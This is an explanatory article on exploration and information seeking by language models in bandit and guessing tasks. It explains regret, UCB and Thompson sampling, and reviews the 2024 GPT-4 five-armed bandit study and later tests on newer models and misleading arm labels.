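# How language models explore and seek information in bandit and guessing tasks

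## Bandits, guessing games and what it means to seek information

A language model is a program that continues a given text with words that its training has made likely to come next. Developers now use these models to build agents, which take one action after another and receive the results. An agent often lacks facts it needs to act well. It can act on what it already knows or use some of its actions to find out more. Researchers use two kinds of task, both much older than language models, to test how the models handle this choice. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns about an option only by choosing it. In a guessing game such as Twenty Questions or Battleship, the player asks questions to find something hidden.

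Both tasks can be given to a model in a prompt. The experimenter writes out the rules, the model replies with a choice or a question, and the experimenter adds the outcome to the prompt and asks again. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during the task, so any learning happens *in-context*, from the text of the prompt alone. Both tasks are appealing in large part because we can work out mathematically what a good player would do.

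### The bandit problem

The bandit problem dates from 1933, when William R. Thompson published an article prompted by medical trials. He was concerned that it was cruel to run them without shifting patients towards the drug that seemed to work. The name comes from the 1950s. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush ran trials on mice, which had to choose between the two ends of a T-shaped maze. To give people the same choice, they used a specially built machine with two levers. It was called a "two-armed bandit" because a slot machine, which had one lever and took your money, was known as a "one-armed bandit".

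Their textbook illustrates the difficulty with such a machine after ten pulls, five on each lever. The left lever has paid 10 dollars twice and nothing three times, an average of 4 dollars. The right lever has paid 10 dollars once and nothing four times, an average of 2 dollars. Ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better, but five pulls are little evidence, and the right lever's lower average may just be due to bad luck. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best so far, here the left lever. *Exploration* means choosing an option to learn about it, even if it looks worse now.

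Many experiments use a simpler version, the Bernoulli bandit. It has K arms, and arm *a* pays 1 with a fixed probability μₐ and 0 otherwise. The player has to explore because it sees only the payout of the arm it chose. If the player also saw what the other arms would have paid, it could learn about all of them while pulling its favourite.

The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Over n rounds with rewards X₁ to Xₙ,

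regret = n × (highest μₐ) − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ],

where E stands for the average over the luck of the draws. Every player should expect some regret on some machines, since nobody knows the best arm at the start. What matters is how it grows. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. A player that settles on the wrong arm for good loses the same amount every round for as long as the game lasts.

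### How greedy choice gets stuck

The simplest rule, called *greedy* choice, is to try each arm once and then always choose the arm with the best average reward so far. It fails surprisingly often.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 explored poorly under most prompts. It used a bandit with five arms, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.4. If a player tries each arm once, the best arm gives no reward with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. The draws are independent, so both happen in 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%, of runs.

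In those runs the best arm now has an average of exactly 0. Some other arm has had at least one success, so its average will always stay above 0, and greedy choice never goes back to the best arm. Playing longer doesn't help, because only another trial of the best arm could correct the mistake caused by one unlucky draw. From then on the player loses 0.2 a round on average. Averaged over all runs, lucky and unlucky, the loss is about 0.07 a round, or 70 units of reward in a thousand rounds.

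Greedy choice can also fail when the best arm gives a reward on its first trial but then does badly enough that its average drops below another arm's. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each, and in 48% of them greedy choice never picked the best arm in the second half. Giving every arm more trials at the start makes this failure rarer but does not rule it out, because its probability shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of starting trials.

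Greedy choice goes wrong because it treats an average from one trial the same as an average from a thousand. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The player has won 600 of 1,000 pulls on the first arm, 400 of 1,000 on the second, and two of five on the third. The second and third arms have the same average, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could easily be better. A player with many rounds left should try the third arm more, which greedy choice will probably never do.

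One obvious patch is to pick an arm at random now and then, a rule known as ε-greedy, where ε is the share of random rounds. This frees the player from the trap, but the random rounds are split equally between the hopeless second arm and the promising third, however much evidence accumulates.

### UCB and Thompson sampling

Two better rules take account of how much the player knows about each arm. *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, gives every arm a score and picks the highest:

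score of arm *a* = average reward of *a* so far + √(C / nₐ).

Here nₐ is the number of times the player has chosen the arm, and C sets the size of the bonus. Arms the player has tried less often get a larger bonus, so UCB treats each arm as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be.

After the bad start on the five-arm machine, UCB can return to the best arm. Suppose C is 1, the value that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, and only one of the four inferior arms gave a reward on its first trial. That arm scores 1 + 1 = 2, while each of the others, including the best arm, scores 0 + 1 = 1. UCB plays the rewarded arm, as greedy choice would. If that arm then fails twice, its average drops to 0.5 and then to 0.33, its bonus to 0.71 and then to 0.58, and its score to 1.21 and then to 0.91. The other four arms still score 1, so UCB plays one of them next. In the same simulations in which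 greedy choice ignored the best arm 48% of the time, UCB did so 2% of the time. In the standard version that Russo and colleagues describe, C grows slowly with the number of rounds played, so an arm's score gradually rises for as long as the player doesn't choose it.

*Thompson sampling*, the rule from Thompson's 1933 article, gets a similar result by drawing at random. The player keeps a belief about each arm, which is a distribution over the plausible values of its payout probability. In each round, the player draws one value at random from each belief, chooses the arm with the highest draw, and updates the belief about that arm. When arms pay 1 or 0, the belief is a beta distribution, which is easy to update because two counts, α and β, define it. Both start at 1, which makes all values between 0 and 1 equally plausible. A success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β. The mean of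 the belief is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the counts rise.

After the same bad start, the lucky arm has counts (2, 1) and a mean of 0.67, while the best arm and the other three have counts (1, 2) and a mean of 0.33. The curves are wide and overlap, so the lucky arm has about a 61% chance of the highest draw and each of the other four has just under 10%. The best arm therefore has a nearly 10% chance of a second trial in the next round, while under greedy choice it has none.

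In the three-arm case, Thompson sampling would pick the well-tested good arm about 82% of the time, the barely tested one 18% and the well-tested bad one practically never. These percentages match each arm's probability of being the best of the three on the evidence so far, so the rule wastes few trials on arms that are unlikely to be best. Under both UCB and Thompson sampling, regret provably grows at worst roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is far slower than the steady loss of a stuck player.

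### When finding out is worth the price

Exploring in a bandit means giving up reward now for a chance to get more later, so information is useful only while there are still choices it could improve.

Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 6. A new lever also gives a fixed reward, but the player doesn't know whether it is 9 (probability 1/4) or 3 (probability 3/4). The new lever gives 4.5 on average, so trying it once means giving up an average of 1.5. In return, the player has a one in four chance of earning 3 more on every later pull, an average gain of 0.75 per pull. The trial therefore lowers the average total reward if no pulls or only one pull remains afterward, and breaks even if two remain. If ten remain, the average gain on later pulls is 7.5, compared with the 1.5 given up.

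Having time left to play isn't enough to make trying the new lever worthwhile, though. If it could pay only 5 or 1, with the same odds, one trial would clear up just as much uncertainty as before but be worth nothing, because the player would go back to the first lever either way.

Exploring too much can also lead to higher regret than not exploring. Russo and colleagues simulated a recommendation problem in which a program shows a list of 100 items out of 1,000 and the user clicks on the first one that appeals, if any does. Over 20,000 rounds, the standard UCB bonus led to a regret of about 1,223. Removing the bonus, which leaves greedy choice, reduced regret to 135. A bonus one-twentieth of the standard size gave 115, and Thompson sampling gave 72. The full bonus did badly because it scored lists as if all 100 items were as good as they could plausibly be at the same time, which is rarely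 true.

A good player therefore explores early, concentrates on arms that might turn out best, and then stops exploring. Thompson sampling explores less as its beliefs narrow, but in its plain form it doesn't account for how many rounds remain. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a machine with many arms while waiting for friends to finish another game. If he expects to make fewer pulls than there are arms, he does better to stay with the best of the first few he tries, and Thompson sampling may work poorly for him.

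### Guessing games and the worth of a question

Asking a question in a guessing game earns no reward and uses up a turn, so a question is useful only for its answer. Information theory provides a way to score questions.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

For equally likely candidates, this is the number of times you can halve the set before one is left, so 64 candidates carry 6 bits.

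The *expected information gain* of a question is the average drop in entropy that the player should expect from it, computed before the answer is known. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, write it as a sum over the possible answers *d*:

expected gain = Σ p(*d*) × [H before the question − H after answer *d*].

Suppose the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for 8 of the 64 candidates and "no" for the other 56. A "yes" has probability 1/8 and leaves 8 candidates, or 3 bits of uncertainty, for a gain of 3 bits. A "no" has probability 7/8 and leaves 56 candidates, or 5.81 bits, for a gain of 0.19 bits. The average gain is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits.

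| Split of the 64 candidates | Gain if "yes" | Gain if "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 / 32 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 8 / 56 | 3 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1 / 63 (naming one candidate) | 6 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.12 bits |

A yes/no question yields at most 1 bit of information on average. Naming a candidate outright can win the game immediately, which may be why it tempts players, but on average they learn very little from it.

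A game takes fewer turns when each question yields more information. *Information theory and coding* (Sutera, 2019) compares two classroom games from a textbook by David MacKay. In one, a player has to identify a whole number from 0 to 63, and six questions that each halve the remaining possibilities always suffice. In the other, a submarine hides in one square of an eight-by-eight grid, and the player can only fire at single squares. Both games start with 6 bits of uncertainty, but in the submarine game the first miss yields only 0.0227 bits and the second 0.0230, so the player needs about 32 shots on average to locate the submarine.

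Questions with more than two possible answers can gain more than 1 bit. Rothe and colleagues analysed 605 questions from 40 people playing a kind of Battleship, with three coloured ships on a partly uncovered six-by-six board. Players could ask anything with a one-word answer, such as "How long is the blue ship?", which has three possible answers. A question about a tile whose colour already follows from the rest of the board gains nothing. The questions with the highest gain tend to be unwieldy, such as asking for the length of the red ship plus ten times that of the blue plus a hundred times that of the purple, which packs three answers into one number. People preferred short questions, so they did not always ask the most informative ones the rules allowed. Rothe and colleagues' model predicted people's questions well only when it accounted for both informativeness and brevity.

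### Exploring without wanting to know

Trying a neglected arm doesn't show that a player is curious. UCB also tries neglected arms, but only because it scores each arm by its average reward plus a square-root term that is larger for arms tried less often. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents exploration in Thompson sampling as automatic too, since the draws that determine its choices vary while its beliefs are uncertain.

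An example from Russo and colleagues shows that Thompson sampling does not value information as such. In a version with 64 ordinary arms, one always pays 1 and the rest always pay 0. There is also a special arm, which never pays more than 1/2, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary arm is the winner. A player who valued information would pull the special arm first, learn all 6 bits, and collect 1 in every round after that. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because it only picks arms that might be the best, and the special arm can't be. Instead, like the submarine hunter, it rules out one option at a time, and it needs about 32 pulls on average to find the winner.

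Some algorithms do assign a value to information. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proposes a rule that minimizes the ratio of the squared expected loss in reward to the expected gain in information. But the rule counts only information about which action is best.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues define exploration as the capability to "deliberately gather information in order to evaluate alternatives and reduce uncertainty". A list of chosen arms can show that a player gathered information, but we need other evidence to tell whether it did so deliberately and for what purpose.

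### Four readings of a model's information seeking

If a language model goes back to the neglected arm or asks a question that splits the candidates in half, at least four explanations are possible.

Reducing uncertainty might be a goal in itself for the model. Such a model would give up reward for information that cannot improve any later choice, for instance by trying a little-known arm on the last pull.

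Gaining information might instead be an *instrumental goal*, one the model pursues because it serves another goal, such as a high score. The model would then explore more when many rounds remain, stop as they run out, and not seek facts that could not change its actions.

The behaviour could also be a by-product of imitating how people play. Language models learn from text written by people, including text about games, experiments and gambling. A model that imitates this text would show human habits, such as preferring short questions to the most informative ones, and it would explore more when the prompt more closely resembled text in which people explore.

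Finally, the model may have no tendency to seek information. In that case, its uncertainty about an option would not affect its choices once we control for average rewards, and its questions would be no more informative than random ones of the same kind. Any variety in its play would come from noise or from quirks such as favouring the first label on a list.

Ordinary play does little to distinguish some of these readings. In Twenty Questions, a player who wants only to win still needs information, so the first two readings predict nearly the same questions. Their predictions differ on the last pulls of a bandit task, or wherever a player can give up reward to learn a fact it has no use for.

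## The 2024 test of GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

By 2024, researchers had shown that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to explore when trained on records of decisions by bandit algorithms or experts. It was less clear whether ordinary language models explore without such training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested three such models on bandits described entirely in the prompt, and several later studies reused their task or followed up on their findings.

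The three models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both in OpenAI's June 2023 versions, and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. All three are now old, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for this version of GPT-4. The failure rates below apply to these 2023 models.

### Five buttons and 32 prompts

The main task used the five-armed machine from the previous section, on which the best arm pays out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In the most basic prompt, the model is in a room with five coloured buttons and has to maximize its total reward over a stated number of rounds. Each round, it receives a list of its past choices and rewards and has to name the next button without explaining its choice.

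Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five features of this prompt, each with two options, giving 2⁵ = 32 prompts. They had reason to think each change might help.

| Feature | Basic prompt | Alternative | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Pressing buttons | Choosing advertisements for website visitors | Bandit algorithms often do this job, so the model may recall them |
| Framing | Neutral | A hint that the task calls for exploration | It may also bring bandit algorithms to mind |
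| History | Every past choice and reward | Number of plays and average reward for each arm | The model doesn't have to do the arithmetic |
| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm, from which a program draws one | The model may know a good mix but be bad at drawing from it |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Chain of thought, or written reasoning before the answer | It helps with many other tasks |

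They also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, so any exploration has to come from the model itself. At temperature 1 it may switch arms by chance. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it, so for this model they added a *reinforced* chain-of-thought version, which repeated the request at the end of the prompt.

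Each round of a game required a separate query to the model, so a full test would have been too expensive. GPT-3.5 played 20 games with each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 was slower and cost about ten times as much, so it played only 10 games with each of 10 combinations.

### Why reward was a poor measure

On this machine, 100 rounds are too few to score a player reliably by its total reward. A player that always chooses the best arm earns 60 on average, and one that never does earns 40. Luck alone moves the total of a single game by about 5 in either direction, and the average of ten games by about 1.6. Even Thompson sampling and greedy choice had median totals only about 1.5 apart.

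Total reward can be misleading. With the basic prompt, GPT-4's median total was about 52.5, compared with 51 for UCB, but in five of its ten games GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds.

This is possible because the games fell into two groups. In some, GPT-4 found the best arm almost immediately and stayed with it, so it explored very little. In the others, it rarely chose the best arm. If half of a player's games earn 60 and the other half 40, the average is 50, close to what UCB earns while it is still losing reward to exploration. The difference shows up only in longer games, because GPT-4 keeps losing 0.2 a round in the games where it rarely chooses the best arm, while UCB explores less and less.

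Krishnamurthy and colleagues checked this with 20 games of 500 rounds each. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm and never returned to it in more than 60% of the games, and its reward now fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

For the shorter games they therefore relied on two signs of trouble that don't depend on the luck of the payouts. The first is a *suffix failure*, a game in which the player never chooses the best arm after some round. Their main statistic counts the games in which the player never chooses it in the second half. Such a player is probably stuck, as a greedy player is after an unlucky start.

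A *uniform-like failure* is the opposite problem, in which the player keeps choosing all arms about equally often and makes no use of what it has learned. The measure for it is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averaged over games and multiplied by the number of arms. The result is 1 if the player divides its rounds evenly and 0 if it always leaves at least one arm untried. Random choice gives about 0.74 over 100 rounds, because some arm gets less than an even share by chance. A good player's score should fall during the game as the player drops the bad arms.

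### How GPT-4 failed

The table below shows the results for the button scenario. The reward score is 0 for a player that averages a reward of 0.4 per round and 1 for one that averages 0.6. The "leading arm" is the one with the best average so far. The algorithms played 1,000 games each. GPT-4 played 10 games with each prompt, at temperature 0 unless the table lists a different temperature.

| Player | Median reward score | Games with a suffix failure | Evenness | Rounds on the leading arm |
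|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| Basic, answer as probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Basic + chain of thought | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic + summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
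| Basic + hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% |
| The same, answer as probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Hint + summary + reinforced chain of thought | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 lost the best arm about as often as greedy choice does, even though it chose the leading arm in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling. Its other choices did little to help it find the best arm. Its evenness of 0.03 means that it chose each game's least-used arm less than once on average, and in at least three of the ten games it never tried at least one of the five arms. It also tended to stay with one arm for several rounds at a time.

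None of the changes to the history, framing or reasoning fixed the problem by itself. The summary alone made GPT-4 almost perfectly greedy, perhaps because it could see the averages and picked the highest. With the hint alone, GPT-4 failed in seven of ten games. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the changes interacted, and they could not tell which ones improved play and which made it worse.

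The two prompts that asked for probabilities prevented suffix failures but led to uniform-like failures. One of them also included the hint, the summary and chain of thought, but GPT-4 still spread its choices more evenly than either algorithm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran 20 games of 200 rounds using the basic prompt with probabilities, with and without the summary. The algorithms' choices became less even over time, but GPT-4's did not, and it earned much less than they did.

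The other models did worse. With the hint, the summary and chain of thought at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 lost the best arm in 17 of 20 games and chose the leading arm in nearly every round. Llama 2 lost the best arm in at least half of its games with every prompt.

GPT-4 did much better on an easier machine with four arms, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. In the button scenario it had no suffix failures with any of the nine prompts tested, though it played only three games with each. With most of these prompts it chose the leading arm in over 90% of rounds. Greedy choice also earns a high reward on this machine, so good play there is weak evidence of exploration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make the same point about a test by Wu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 quickly found the better of two arms whose reward probabilities were 0.6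 apart.

### The one prompt that worked

Only one combination avoided both kinds of failure on the harder machine. In it, GPT-4 played at temperature 0 in the button scenario and received a hint, a summary of the history and the reinforced request for chain of thought. In the printed example of this prompt, the hint is just the opening "You are a bandit algorithm", and the summary lists the number of presses and average reward for each button, including buttons pressed "0 times".

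To check the result, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran 40 more games of 200 rounds each. They also ran 40 games in which the raw list of past choices and rewards replaced the summary.

| Player, 200 rounds | Median reward score | Games with a suffix failure | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.59 | 0% | 0.23 |
| UCB | 0.70 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 47% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 with summary | 0.54 | 3% | 0.29 |
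| GPT-4 with raw history | 0.65 | 12% | 0.11 |

With the summary, GPT-4 switched arms often, and in almost every game it slowly came to choose the best arm more often, much as Thompson sampling does. With the raw history, its play looked more like UCB's, except in the games where it permanently stopped choosing the best arm.

The successful prompt still had the lowest median reward of the five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count it as a success because a player that keeps returning to the best arm should eventually earn more. That is a reasonable forecast, and the 500-round games with the basic prompt support the idea that players that stop returning to the best arm fall behind. But the researchers did not run the successful prompt for 500 rounds, so we don't know how long it would take to catch up.

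### Two interpretations of the success

Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two interpretations. The favourable one is that the best models of the time needed only a carefully designed prompt to explore reliably.

The unfavourable interpretation is that GPT-4 needed the summary, and that no such summary may be available in harder tasks. With five arms, a simple program can count plays and average rewards. But if the task is to choose advertisements for a website, and the best one depends on who is visiting, there may be thousands of combinations of visitor and advertisement. Most will have come up once or never, so a list of averages is hardly shorter than the raw history. A useful summary would have to estimate how visitors' traits affect their clicks, for example with a regression, and whoever designed it would have solved much of the problem for the model.

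A test by Park and colleagues, described by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, fits the unfavourable interpretation. They gave the same five-armed bandit to GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o, asking for chain of thought and an answer in probabilities. Their prompt used *importance weighting* instead of raw rewards, dividing each result by the probability of choosing that arm so that results from rarely chosen arms counted for more. Both models succeeded with this prompt. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o stopped choosing the best arm in some games.

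Krishnamurthy and colleagues call external summarization "essential" for good behaviour in the conference version of their paper, but "important" in their preprint of October 2024. "Important" is the safer word, because the direct comparison produced only six failures, five in 40 games with the raw history and one in 40 with the summary. If the format made no difference, six failures would still split at least this unevenly by chance about one time in five.

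### Too greedy or too even?

A model might do badly because it is too greedy and stops choosing the best arm, or because it spreads its choices too evenly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked at single choices to find out which. They generated histories of 30 rounds by choosing arms at random, by running UCB and by running Thompson sampling. GPT-3.5 made one choice for each of 50 histories from each source, with four different prompts. They did not run this test on GPT-4. They recorded how often GPT-3.5 chose the leading arm and how often it chose the arm with the fewest trials so far.

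Even a good algorithm has no fixed rate for either. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46% of random histories but in only 9% of its own histories. In a random history, an arm can have few trials by chance and still look promising, whereas in UCB's own histories an arm usually has few trials because it did badly.

With the summary alone, GPT-3.5 chose the leading arm 82% to 94% of the time, which looks too greedy. With the hint alone, it did so about 20% of the time, as random choice among five arms would. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged that the results with the basic prompt and with chain of thought alone fell within the range of the two algorithms, although both prompts fail over whole games. But with the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 chose the leading arm 34% to 50% of the time, below the algorithms' 53% to 84%. They concluded that choices in single rounds could not settle whether the models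 are too greedy or spread their choices too evenly. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model* (2025) later tested exploration and exploitation in separate tasks.

### How much ten games can tell us

GPT-4 often stopped choosing the best arm. Seven of the ten prompts led to suffix failures, with 32 failures in 70 games. At UCB's failure rate, there would have been one or two.

Comparisons between prompts are much weaker. Ordinary chain of thought led to three failures in ten games and the reinforced version to none, a difference that chance would produce about one time in five. A prompt that fails in a quarter of games would also get through ten games without a failure about 6% of the time. The 40 additional games are better evidence, especially since Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran them after they had chosen the winning prompt. Even so, a prompt that fails in 10% of games would fail at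 most once in 40 games about 8% of the time.

We also don't know how far the success extends to other settings, because the published results don't include GPT-4 with the reinforced prompt for the advertisement scenario or the easier machine. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in all three games of the advertisement scenario on the harder machine.

### What the scores leave open about motive

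The prompts told the model to maximize its total reward, so even good exploration could be only a means to that reward. The model could also be imitating, since a model told that it is a bandit algorithm may continue the text with the choices such an algorithm would make. Its resemblance to Thompson sampling doesn't show that it values information either, because that algorithm explores without assigning any value to information.

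Failure is just as hard to interpret. A model could miss the best arm because it has no tendency to seek information, or because it tries to learn about the arms but keeps miscounting their results.

The failure measures would count against a player that cared only about reducing its uncertainty. The payouts of all five arms are equally variable, so the best way to learn all five probabilities is to divide the rounds evenly. That would give an evenness close to 1 and count as a uniform-like failure. GPT-4's most even play scored only 0.49, below the 0.74 of random choice, and that was with a prompt where a program chose each arm at random according to GPT-4's probabilities.

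Whole games also make it hard to tell whether a player chose an arm for its high average or for its uncertainty. A player that favors arms with high averages learns more about them, while arms with low averages remain uncertain. To test whether a model chooses arms because they are uncertain, an experimenter has to control what the model has seen of each arm, so that two arms can have the same average but different numbers of trials.

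## Later bandit tests with newer models, other labels and direct instructions

The 2024 failures came from models that OpenAI and Meta released in 2023. Later studies cover some newer models, though seldom in a full bandit game. GPT-5 has played two-armed bandits, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version, has picked the best arm from finished records. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two freely downloadable models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, have played three-armed ones. None of these experiments includes a Claude model from Anthropic or the largest models that the leading companies released in 2026, so we can't infer how those models would play.

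Researchers still use the 2024 set-up. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without further training, uses the same kind of bandit and counts suffix failures.

### Picking the best arm from a record

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploring and exploiting separately to tell poor exploration from poor use of the evidence. Both had also worked on the 2024 study.

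A test of exploitation put a finished record of results from a five-armed bandit in the prompt and asked for the arm with the highest average reward. Every arm had the same number of results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes as the record grew longer and as the top two averages got closer, while GPT-5-mini was right every time.

This only partly explains why GPT-4 did badly in 2024 when it saw just a raw list of past rewards. GPT-4 also lost the best arm in six of ten games when the only change to the prompt was that it listed the averages.

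GPT-5 models were less reliable on *contextual* bandits, where the best arm depends on the situation. In one version, each of two buttons had a payout that depended on two numbers shown on a screen. GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression, a standard method for fitting straight-line relationships, did better than both. When GPT-4 could run Python code, it did better than GPT-5.2, though that experiment cost about 70 dollars and took more than six hours. In a text version, the contexts were things in a room, and the rewards didn't follow a straight-line relationship. Linear regression found the best action only 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did worse.

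The exploration half covers tasks with too many options to try one by one. In one task, a model picked 10 films out of 1,682. A UCB program then played 1,000 rounds with those ten, using one viewer's ratings as rewards. It earned about 735 with Mistral-7B's picks, 672 with Qwen-2.5's and 570 with ten random films. In another task, GPT-4o read a research paper's abstract and suggested titles, which earned more the closer they were to the real one. For papers on general relativity, five suggestions earned 0.68 per round on average, compared with 0.40 for a program that retrieved titles of related papers.

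Harris and Slivkins conclude that language models are good at suggesting what to explore when the options have meaningful names. This is a different skill from the one the 2024 study tested. The model uses its training to guess which films people like, and UCB alone determines when to try an uncertain option. A model could therefore do well without ever giving up reward to learn something.

### Locking onto one partner

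If arithmetic were the only obstacle, GPT-5 should explore well when the prompt supplies the averages. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. A model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two partners. Partner A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and partner B with probability 0.5, but the model didn't know these probabilities. Each round, the prompt listed how often the model had asked each partner and how often that partner had been right. It also told the model to reason carefully and said that a partner with very few attempts "may be underexplored".

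Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 games. In a typical game, the model settled on one partner, A or B, within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the questions. Often it chose the worse partner. UCB gave most of its questions to A but kept trying B. When Choi and colleagues varied A's success rate from 10% to 90%, GPT-5 spread its questions somewhat more than the other two models in several settings, but still often settled early. Qwen2.5-7B often gave almost every question to A even when A was right only 10% of the time.

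When the partners' success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, ending up with the worse one is weak evidence of poor play. Even a player that gave each partner 25 questions would see A ahead only about 72% of the time, and relying on B for the whole game gives only five fewer correct answers on average than relying on A. The early commitment is stronger evidence, because a few answers can't justify it. In an easier setting, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Qwen2.5-7B ended half its games mostly choosing the worse partner in the last ten rounds, which is no better than picking a partner at random at the start and keeping it.

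The prompt included a hint about exploration, a summary of the history and a request to reason, as did the one prompt that worked for GPT-4 in 2024, but GPT-4 still stuck to one option. This suggests that combining these three elements doesn't get GPT-4 to explore in every setting. It isn't a failed replication, because the two tests used different scenarios and wordings, and the gap between the options was smaller in this one.

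*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between gathering evidence and using it. In the task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the one that favours red. The presses earn nothing, so the player gives up no reward by exploring. The researchers calculated how much success each player lost through badly chosen presses and how much through a final answer that didn't fit the evidence.

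Across eight models, long reasoning reduced the loss from bad final answers by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from bad presses by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at the final answer, but all the models chose their presses less well than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case. GPT-5 without long reasoning pressed buttons almost independently of what it had seen.

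The best strategy in this task is to keep pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be the odd one out. A player that kept pressing the button it knew least about would also lose points, so the models' bad presses don't show that they explored too little.

*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B chose the best arm in 89% of rounds, compared with 51% for Thompson sampling. This result is hard to use until someone explains the paper's figures, which don't fit the two-armed machine it describes, whose arms pay with probability 0.65 and 0.3. The paper credits Qwen3-4B with 11,150 rewards in 12,500 rounds, but always choosing the better arm would earn about 8,125. It also lists random choice as finding the better arm 32% of the time instead of 50%.

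### Labels that help and labels that mislead

Language models read the names of a bandit's arms as well as the rewards, while a bandit algorithm uses only the rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much these names matter. The machine had three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and each game lasted ten rounds. The prompt was based on the one that worked in 2024 and listed the number of trials and average reward for each arm.

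They used four kinds of label:

- *Meaningless* labels were random strings such as "f4tjo5".
- *Rank* labels called the arms "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
- *Sentiment* labels were adjectives such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive".
- *World-knowledge* labels described options that a reader could rank from general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field.

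In the helpful version, the best arm had the most promising label. The misleading version swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The tests used three scenarios: an openly described bandit problem, planting crops, and recommending clothes to a user whose tastes and climate the prompt described. Each model played ten games under each condition.

The table shows regret on a scale where always choosing the best arm scores 0 and always choosing the worst scores 1. Choosing at random scores 0.5 on average. In the paired entries, the first number is for helpful labels and the second for misleading ones. These games had no noise, so each arm always gave the same reward.

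| Model and scenario | Meaningless | Rank | Sentiment | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, bandit | 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.29 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, farm | 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, clothing | 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, bandit | 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.51 | – |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, farm | 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.01 / 0.97 |
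| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | 0.47 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
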